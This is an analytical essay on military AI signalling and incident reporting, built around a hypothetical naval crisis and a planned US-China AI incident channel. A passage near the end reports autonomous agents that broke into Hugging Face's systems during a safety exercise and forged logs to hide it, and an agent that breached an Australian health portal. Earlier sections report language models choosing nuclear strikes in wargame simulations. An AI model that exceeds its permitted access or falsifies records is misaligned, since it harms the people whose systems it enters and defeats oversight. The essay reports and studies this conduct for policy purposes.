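Language can have a similar effect. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear weapon in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The rest of the prompt was identical and in English. Two navies could therefore buy the same model and get different advice because their officers work in different languages.

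The researchers were asking what one's own side should do, so none of this measures how well models interpret a rival's signals. The effect on signals would be indirect. If Corvia acted on advice that changed from one run to the next, Meland would see Corvia's behaviour change and might look for a policy change that had never happened.

### How often models threaten and attack

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to draw wide attention to this subject. It used five now-obsolete models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 turns, choosing among 27 actions. Posturing scored 4 points, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60, while a step towards peace scored −2.

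All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the course of the simulations. But a high escalation score does not necessarily mean violence, because seven acts of posturing count as much as one attack. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-4 had an average score of 9.78 and never used violence. Llama-2-Chat averaged only 4.44, yet 2.6% of its actions were violent and another 0.2% were nuclear. The choice between a force trigger and a signal trigger should therefore be based on the separate categories, not the total score.

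Later work shows how much such results depend on the instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. They added fewer than 50 words telling the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted. The average score fell by 57%, posturing by more than 40%, and violent escalation by more than 80%.

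A larger fall in attacks than in posturing is good for safety, but it would make threats harder to interpret. Suppose a model had produced 100 acts of posturing and 10 attacks. If posturing fell by 40% and attacks by 80%, there would be 60 acts of posturing and two attacks. The ratio would go from one attack for every ten acts of posturing to one for every thirty, so a larger share of the reports about signals would be false alarms.

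Jensen and colleagues found a similar gap in the newer models they tested. These models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers about escalation and threatening to use them in 8–22%, depending on the model. If real military commands behaved this way, a rule triggered only by force would miss most of that behavior, while a rule that included threats would produce a large number of reports.

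Some models chose not to launch a nuclear attack even when retaliation was impossible. Touchent gave nine models a single decision in which their country had nuclear weapons, its opponent had none, and launching guaranteed victory. When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in 30 English-language runs, while GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched every time. The prompt described the decision as part of an academic simulation and did not mention civilians, so the launches are weak evidence about what these models would advise in a real crisis.

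Fewer studies compare models with people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), models and expert players played a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, and their choices matched on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or asked only for a decision.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of American students in four crisis exercises, one of them about a wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students in 25–54% of decisions in the first round and 16–33% in the second. The models' choices became significantly more severe between the rounds, and the students' also became more severe. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, so a reader who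 relied on those explanations might have missed the escalation.

### When the target is a drone

In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players retaliated less forcefully for the loss of an uncrewed aircraft than for the loss of a crewed one. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a planned strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States also did not retaliate with force after the 2023 collision over the Black Sea.

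Destroying another country's drone is a use of force, so it would meet a force-only trigger, even though the drone's owner may treat the attack as a warning. A radar lock on a crewed frigate uses no force but could well be more dangerous. Whether an event involved force is therefore a poor guide to how urgent it is, and a report should at least state whether anyone was on board.

This evidence suggests that uncrewed craft can make a crisis easier to control. It doesn't show that AI has the same effect, because the uncrewed aircraft in Lin-Greenberg's games had remote pilots. A government might react differently if it thought a machine had chosen to attack.

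Cheap drones may also give a rival less warning. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* argues that autonomous weapons make threats more credible because a state can project power without a large mobilisation. But mobilisation is also one of the signs intelligence agencies look for. If Corvia can threaten Meland without calling up reservists or moving a fleet, Meland will have fewer clues about whether the threat is serious.

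### A fabricated surrender

In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. It spread on social media, and hackers placed it on a Ukrainian news channel's website. The Ukrainian government had already warned people to expect such a fake. Zelensky quickly denied it in a video of his own. Ukraine's forces kept fighting, and there is no sign that the fake changed the course of the war.

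The fake was easy to defeat because Zelensky could reply and his soldiers could check the order with their own chain of command. Meland would have a harder time with a fake video of Corvia's minister threatening to attack, because it might not believe Corvia's denial. Corvia could also make a real threat and later say the video was fake.

This is a problem for a rule that covers words, because Meland might have to report the minister's speech in (a) before it knew whether he had given it. It would be more useful to ask Corvia through the channel whether the speech was genuine. Corvia might lie, but it would at least have to commit to an answer.

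### From simulations to real commands

None of the simulations shows how often AI would cause trouble in a real headquarters. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses language models to test theories of international relations, says its primary aim is not to claim that the models directly mirror human decision-makers or states.

Commanders also have choices that the models in the study by Jensen and colleagues lacked, such as contacting the rival privately, consulting allies or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, usually to combine the existing options or attach conditions to them. Jensen and colleagues add that a model with an organisation's own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the versions they tested.

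Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This makes the launches in Payne's and Touchent's games less worrying as predictions. But those promises concern the use of the weapons, so they don't necessarily stop software from influencing an alert, an exercise or an assessment of what a rival intends, which are the signals another country would have to interpret.

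Relying on careful instructions alone would be a mistake. Elbaum and Panter showed that a few dozen words can make a model less aggressive, but in Payne's games GPT-5.2 played much more aggressively when there was a deadline. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), there is currently no method for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Corvia might therefore be unable to promise Meland that its system was safe, even if it wanted to.

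### Proving that AI was involved

Suppose Meland wants to report the radar lock through a channel that accepts only AI incidents. It would have to show that AI was involved, and it has very little evidence. Nobody fired, so there is no wreck to examine. If the vessel kept manoeuvring after Meland jammed its radio link, software may have been steering, but an ordinary autopilot can also hold a course. A very fast reaction suggests automation, but warships had automatic defences long before modern AI.

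Even a recovered wreck might not show whether a person authorised the attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the same loitering munition, a drone that circles before crashing into its target, may switch between attacks authorised by a person and attacks carried out by its AI. Its hardware would show what the weapon could do, but not which mode it was in.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a two-part test for deciding which military systems need extra oversight. The system must depend on machine learning in a way that creates risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable escalation. It must also contribute, with some autonomy, to decisions or advice about lethal force, so the test covers advisory software. The test is sensible for a regulator who can inspect the system, but a frigate's captain can't apply it to a vessel two miles away because the captain can't inspect that vessel's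 systems.

Corvia could check its own records, but these may be inconclusive too. If software recommended the radar lock and an officer approved it, investigators could not tell from the log whether the officer would have done the same without the software. They also cannot assume that a model's explanation of its advice is accurate. Payne acknowledges that the reasons a model gives may be rationalisations of a choice and not its cause.

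A trigger should therefore not require the state that observes a signal to prove that AI was involved. Meland could not get past the first question in the flowchart by Gomez and colleagues. It could report the uncrewed vessel first and address AI's role later, just as the health regulations let states report an outbreak before they know its cause. Its report could list AI involvement as confirmed, suspected or unknown.

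This rule would cover some remotely controlled craft that have no AI. That seems tolerable, since a radar lock is dangerous whether a person or an AI is in control. A more serious weakness is that the rule would miss crewed ships whose officers were following an AI recommendation. Dropping the word "uncrewed" would fix this, but the channel would then have to handle every dangerous encounter between the two navies.

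The owner of a system can more easily tell whether AI was involved. Meland knows that an AI tool produced the false alert in (d), so a duty to report failures in one's own systems could reasonably apply only when AI was involved. It could also cover a crewed ship that acted on bad advice from software, though governments would still be tempted to hide such failures.

Whether AI was involved may matter less to the targeted state than whether anyone ordered the radar lock and whether Corvia can make the vessel stop.

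### Evidence that would settle the claim

Researchers could test the claim that AI makes military signals harder to read with an experiment on naval officers. They would show every officer the same encounter at sea, but randomly vary whether they described the other vessel as crewed, remotely controlled, autonomous or of an unknown type. Each officer would have either two or twenty minutes to estimate the chance that the vessel was about to fire. The researchers would set the true chance in advance so they could measure how far off the estimates were. The results would support the claim if officers were much less accurate about the autonomous vessel, but not if they were equally inaccurate about all four types.

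The researchers could also give some of the officers advice from a warning tool that is wrong in a known share of cases. They could then measure how often these officers caught its mistakes, and whether having less time made them more likely to follow bad advice.

Researchers should also run Payne's games with human players. If people also did what they announced only 70% of the time under the same rules, the result would be better evidence about the game than about AI. Researchers could have people play one side without knowing whether the opponent was a person or a model, then compare how well they predicted each.

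Experiments would still not show how often real autonomous craft behave in misleading ways. To find out, navies would have to compare their records of encounters with crewed and uncrewed vessels, noting how often each kind caused an alarm and what the other government later said had happened. They would also need the number of encounters that caused no alarm, or uncrewed vessels might look more dangerous only because there were more of them at sea.

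## Whether reporting a signal can itself escalate a crisis, and who should be told

Suppose Meland has read the radar lock correctly and reports it. The report is itself a signal, and it could still make the crisis worse, because Corvia will look for a hidden meaning in it, just as Meland did in the radar lock. A badly timed report may do more harm than the event it describes.

If Meland's president announces on television that a Corvian vessel nearly killed Melandian sailors, voters will expect a response, and the president will find it hard to accept an apology the next day. Corvia may suspect that the president is preparing the public for an attack and send more vessels to the line. The report may also reveal what Meland can detect. If it gives the radar's frequency and the exact time of the lock, Corvia's engineers can work out what the frigate's sensors pick up. Reporting that a hidden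 submarine had approached the line would harm Meland even more, since Corvia might not have known that anyone could track it.

### Warnings that arrive before anyone understands them

Dennis Phua makes a related argument in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Software can flag unusual military activity in seconds, but leaders need much longer to work out what the other side intends. They also need less confidence to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion, so they may raise readiness, increase surveillance or consult allies while they are still guessing. The rival then has to interpret these precautions, and both governments are soon reacting partly to each other's reactions. The rival may see extra surveillance as a search for targets, for example, or talks with allies as the start of a coalition.

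The commentary's main example is China's military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te took office. Other governments could not be sure whether China was making a political point, applying pressure or preparing for a conflict. Phua thinks AI may shorten the time for answering such questions, but the example did not involve an AI failure, and the commentary gives no case in which AI has shortened that time.

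Phua suggests four questions that officials should ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning: whether others will see the response, whether the government can reverse it if the assessment changes, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it closes off options too early. The commentary is about military and diplomatic precautions in general, but the questions also work well as a test for reports. A televised accusation does badly on all four, while a call between two naval officers does much better because only Corvia hears it and Meland can correct it an hour later.

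Unlike most other precautions, a report to the other country can also bring an explanation. Meland may find out the reason for the radar lock by asking Corvia about it. If it moved its fleet instead, it would learn nothing and give Corvia something new to worry about.

RSIS mentions two false alarms that show how much depends on timing and on who receives the message. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

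The Soviet Union's 1971 agreement with the United States on unidentified objects arguably required it to message Washington immediately. But the message would have revealed that Soviet commanders thought they might be under attack, less than four weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner. American officials might have offered reassurance or put their own forces on alert, which would have made the false warning look real. In those few minutes, checking the warning was probably safer than reporting it. A confidential report a week later would have been much less risky, but it would have revealed to the United States that Soviet early-warning satellites were unreliable. The Soviet government kept the episode secret, and it became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Meland would have the same reason to keep its false alert in (d) secret.

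In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance. The notice did not escalate the crisis, but it failed to prevent it because it had not reached the radar operators. A message to a foreign ministry is of little use if nobody passes it on to the people monitoring the radar.

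These cases are decades old, and Phua warns that they do not show that AI will produce similar crises.

### Clashes that both sides kept quiet

Rivals sometimes avoid public reports even when their forces are killing each other. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots flew aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings against American pilots. American officials knew this, but neither government announced it. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that governments stay silent in such cases to keep a war limited. If the United States had publicised the Soviet role, many Americans would have demanded retaliation, and Soviet leaders would have found it harder to back down. By keeping quiet, each government also showed the other that it did not want a wider war.

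This is the best argument against making every use of force public, and it applies to the sinking in (e) as well as to threats. If the patrol boat had a crew of two and sank at night, both governments might prefer to settle the matter privately, which they couldn't do under a rule requiring a press release.

We don't know whether publicizing the Soviet pilots' role in the Korean War would have widened it. Governments also keep secrets to avoid embarrassment, or to keep voters from objecting to a war they might reasonably want to end. Publicity does not always escalate a dispute. After the Black Sea collision, the United States released the drone's video within two days and no fighting followed, though this is only one case and the drone had no crew.

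Carson's argument is mostly about what the public knows. In Korea, both governments already knew about the pilots, so a private notice would have revealed little. It might still have done some harm, because an official message is harder to ignore than an intelligence report, and someone could leak it. A confidential channel should therefore allow informal calls rather than require a signed accusation every time.

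### Four possible recipients

The objection that reports escalate crises therefore depends heavily on who receives them. This table compares four recipients, using the five events at sea.

| Recipient | What the rival learns | Main danger | Events it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state's own staff, through a private log | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | Nobody outside can respond | (a) to (e) |
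| The rival, in confidence | What the other side saw and why it is worried | The rival ignores the notice or reads it as a threat | (b) to (e), and (a) as a question |
| An international body | Depends on the body's rules | Members leak the notice or take sides | (e), and (b) to (d) after the crisis |
| The public | Everything in the report | Leaders find it hard to back down | (e) in most cases, and the others rarely |

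A private log is the safest place to record threats and signals. Meland can enter the minister's speech, the swarm exercise and the radar lock without committing to an interpretation, and can correct an entry later. The log becomes dangerous only if Meland's own officers treat a long list of entries as proof that an attack is coming. But because the log is private, Meland cannot use it to explain to Corvia why Melandian forces have gone on alert.

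Whether a confidential notice from Meland to Corvia escalates the crisis depends largely on its wording. Meland could write, "An uncrewed vessel aimed its radar at our frigate at 14:10. Did you order this?" Corvia would then be free to admit a mistake, whereas it could accept the statement "You have threatened our ship" only by confessing to a breach of the UN Charter. Meland could also leave out the radar's frequency and anything else that would reveal how good its own sensors are.

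The effect of sending Corvia the notice should be compared with the effect of telling it nothing. In (d), an explanation can hardly alarm Corvia more than an unexplained alert, so the objection that reporting escalates a crisis is weakest for the event governments would most like to hide. The objection is much stronger when the rival believes its action is still secret, because the notice reveals that somebody was watching.

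An international body could in principle keep reports confidential, but the Security Council usually circulates complaints about threats as documents, so writing to the Council is close to reporting publicly. States could instead notify a small technical office that published only yearly totals. That office might notice patterns across several disputes, but it would probably be too slow to help during a radar lock, and Corvia would worry about which member states could read its files.

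A public report suits a government that cares more about winning support than keeping a dispute quiet, as the United States did when it warned of the invasion of Ukraine. If Meland hopes to settle the dispute quietly, publishing each signal would be a mistake.

### The channel between the United States and China

The most important attempt to build a confidential channel for AI is between the United States and China. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that American officials announced plans for an incident line before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. The two governments had also just held their first dialogue on AI, as part of their regular consultations on the economy and trade, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

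After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", in a text quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government's text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announced an "AI Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The next exchange would take place "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

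The difference between SI and AI comes from Trump, who thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake and wants all American documents to use "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using its own. The two governments probably mean the same technology. But many people use "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than any human, so an official who wanted to avoid a report could argue that the software steering a patrol vessel is not superintelligence.

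The missing definition of "incident" is a bigger problem. If the two governments used the word as the OECD does, only for events that have caused harm, the channel would not cover a false alert that an officer caught in time. But neither text refers to the OECD, and the governments may have meant something much broader. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the White House did not say when the channel would start or what information each side would share.

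In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about "serious" incidents involving AI, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The word "serious" suggests a high threshold, but it could cover dangerous incidents as well as harmful ones. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

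According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, the subjects Bessent named for future talks also included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Both governments face these dangers, which makes them easier to discuss than a confrontation between their navies.

The United States and China hold separate talks on military crises. Xinhua reported in September that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and their officials discussed the subject in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The American side gave no details of any agreement, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* reports that the two militaries also met in Shanghai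 that month to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

If Corvia and Meland copied this arrangement, the radar lock would presumably go to the navies and a runaway AI agent to the trade officials. The false alert in (d) would fit both channels, and each group could easily leave it to the other. The AI channel's staff might understand the software but lack the authority to discuss troop movements, while the officers on the military line might know why the troops had moved but not why the software was wrong. The two channels would need a way to pass messages to each other within minutes.

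### What the November talks produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement.

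The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two descriptions of the agreement from Bessent. Humans take part in "any military decisions" in the first, and before any "major military operation" in the second. An uncrewed vessel that locks its radar on a frigate without orders would violate the first version but probably not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

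The agreement is also about who makes decisions, so it creates no duty to report. It and a reporting requirement could support each other, since an AI system acting without a person's approval would be an obvious trigger for a report. Neither government has publicly linked the two.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published a result by 5 December. The channel therefore still has no public trigger, threshold or starting date, although the governments may have agreed on some of these privately.

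Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without them, negotiators will find it difficult to write a list of triggers.

### Proposals by Sisson and Jiang

Two researchers, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published more detailed proposals shortly before the September summit. Both took part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises the proposals.

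Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different amount of autonomy.

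Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. In Jiang's scenario, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity on a network. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. Over the hotline, the first government could say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The last option, "under investigation", is especially useful. In the first hour after a radar lock, Corvia may not know what its vessel was doing. If the only choices are "deliberate" and "accidental", Corvia has to guess, and will look dishonest if it guesses wrong. "Under investigation" lets it reply quickly without making a claim it may have to withdraw. A state could also use this option to stall, so the rule would need a deadline for a fuller answer.

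This hotline would cover signals as well as force, because its aim is to explain an event before the other side treats it as an attack. But neither Jiang nor Sisson appears to have proposed reporting verbal threats, and neither government has publicly endorsed their plans.

Sisson separately told VOA that incidents fall into two groups, accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident affected nuclear command systems, she said, both countries' leaders should be told quickly. But the country on the receiving end cannot tell at first whether an incident is an accident or an attack. If a channel handled the two separately, Meland would have to say which kind of incident it was, even though it was calling to find that out.

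A hotline also helps only if somebody answers. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". China had also suspended military contacts in August 2022 after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to restore contacts in November 2023, but UA.News reports that they have seldom used the hotline since.

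This weakens the case for relying on a bilateral notice in a fast crisis. An unanswered call might make things worse if Meland took the silence for guilt. Corvia and Meland could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance that a duty officer may acknowledge a message and promise a reply without consulting anyone. This small concession would at least let the caller know that the other side was looking into the matter.

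### A civil accident that looks like an attack

Governments can only report what they know about. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on a threshold. He also suggested having dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes.

One example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke in during a safety exercise, then tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. The breach was not a military operation, and no government had ordered it.

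To the victim, hundreds of coordinated intruders that covered their tracks would have looked a lot like a state's hackers. Suppose a Corvian company's agents broke into a Melandian port's computers in the same way, during the same two weeks as the radar lock. Meland's analysts would find forged records and a large intrusion from Corvia, and would have good reason to think Corvia was preparing the attack its minister had promised.

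Corvia's government might not be able to correct them. It would know nothing about the intrusion until the company told it, so it might sincerely deny that anything had come from Corvia and later appear to have lied. Because the logs were forged, even an honest company could give the government a false account of what its agents had done. For some time, the only truthful answer would be "under investigation".

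In June, an OpenAI agent breached the Australian government's health data portal, but nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia and the United States are close allies, and the breach did not cause a military crisis. A three-month delay in reporting a similar breach between Corvia and Meland could be much more dangerous.

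A rule triggered only by force would not cover either breach, and neither would a rule about ships, aircraft and troops. Neither breach was a threat, since nobody was trying to send a message. They fit best under the part of the middle position that covers loss of control. The trigger could be "an AI system has entered another country's network without authorisation". A company can establish that this has happened without knowing how the other country will interpret it.

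Domestic reporting matters less for the other events. Corvia's navy does not need a company to tell it about the swarm exercise. But the maker of Meland's warning tool might be the first to find the fault behind (d), and Meland would learn of it sooner if its contract required the company to report such faults.

Triolo also told VOA that an incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. An AI company that expects its report to reach a foreign rival may disclose as little as possible. Corvia could withhold the technical details and send Meland only what it needs to recognise an accident, such as which network the agents entered, when, and whether they had stopped.

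### UNIDIR's exercise

Afina, in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, describes a tabletop exercise that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran at five regional meetings in 2025. It tested how people from governments, companies, universities, civil society and international organisations would handle a military AI incident. The meetings were preparation for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which was due to take place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

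In the first half of the exercise, participants played officials with two months to buy three AI-enabled systems: one for electronic warfare, a swarm of stealthy uncrewed craft to track an adversary's smuggling, and software to help commanders make decisions, including on the use of force. In the second half, they reviewed what happened after a military used an AI system. The system worked as intended at first, but its use had unintended consequences, some as a side effect and some after a malfunction. The European and North American group ran out of time and skipped the second half, so the findings from that half come from the groups for Africa, Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, and West Asia and the Middle East.

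Participants thought a government should immediately suspend the system and send in a specialist unit to retrace the decisions, find the source of the malfunction and check whether anyone had interfered with the system. They wanted contracts to specify when a supplier would be responsible, which matters most to poorer countries that buy from foreign companies. They also worried about commanders relying too heavily on AI when time is short, and wanted a record of what had influenced each decision, which would help Meland explain (d).

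Participants wanted governments to make public statements to maintain trust at home, and to communicate well with the other states concerned, including neighbours and allies. They also thought incidents could serve as case studies for the international community. These aims can conflict. A statement that reassures Meland's voters by blaming Corvia would ruin a confidential conversation with Corvia, so it matters who is told first. The exercise, at least as Afina reports it, did not settle on an order. Participants did note that witnesses may post about an incident on social media, in which case a government might have only an hour or so before it had to comment publicly.

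The exercise also provides little evidence about threats and signals, because participants began after the consequences had occurred. It shows what people think a government should do after something like (e), and perhaps (d), but not whether they would report a radar lock.

The votes in the first half are better evidence about international bodies. Participants each chose three of ten safeguards for every system they were buying. Independent third-party review got a low share of votes across regions and systems, and almost none in West Asia and the Middle East. Some participants worried about confidentiality, though the European and North American group was more open to the idea. The votes were about purchases and were not official positions, but governments that do not want outsiders to examine a new system will probably be even less willing to let them examine one that has just failed.

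Participants also asked who would lead a joint investigation. For an incident with a nuclear aspect, they could name the International Atomic Energy Agency. Military AI has no equivalent, and states disagree about where to create one. Many participants preferred UN processes to initiatives outside the UN, and China also says it wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. REAIM's 2024 Blueprint for Action sets out principles such as safeguards against malfunctions, and some participants welcomed REAIM's emphasis on sharing lessons. Lessons can be shared after a crisis, when the parties can remove the names, places and sensor data that would have made an earlier report dangerous.
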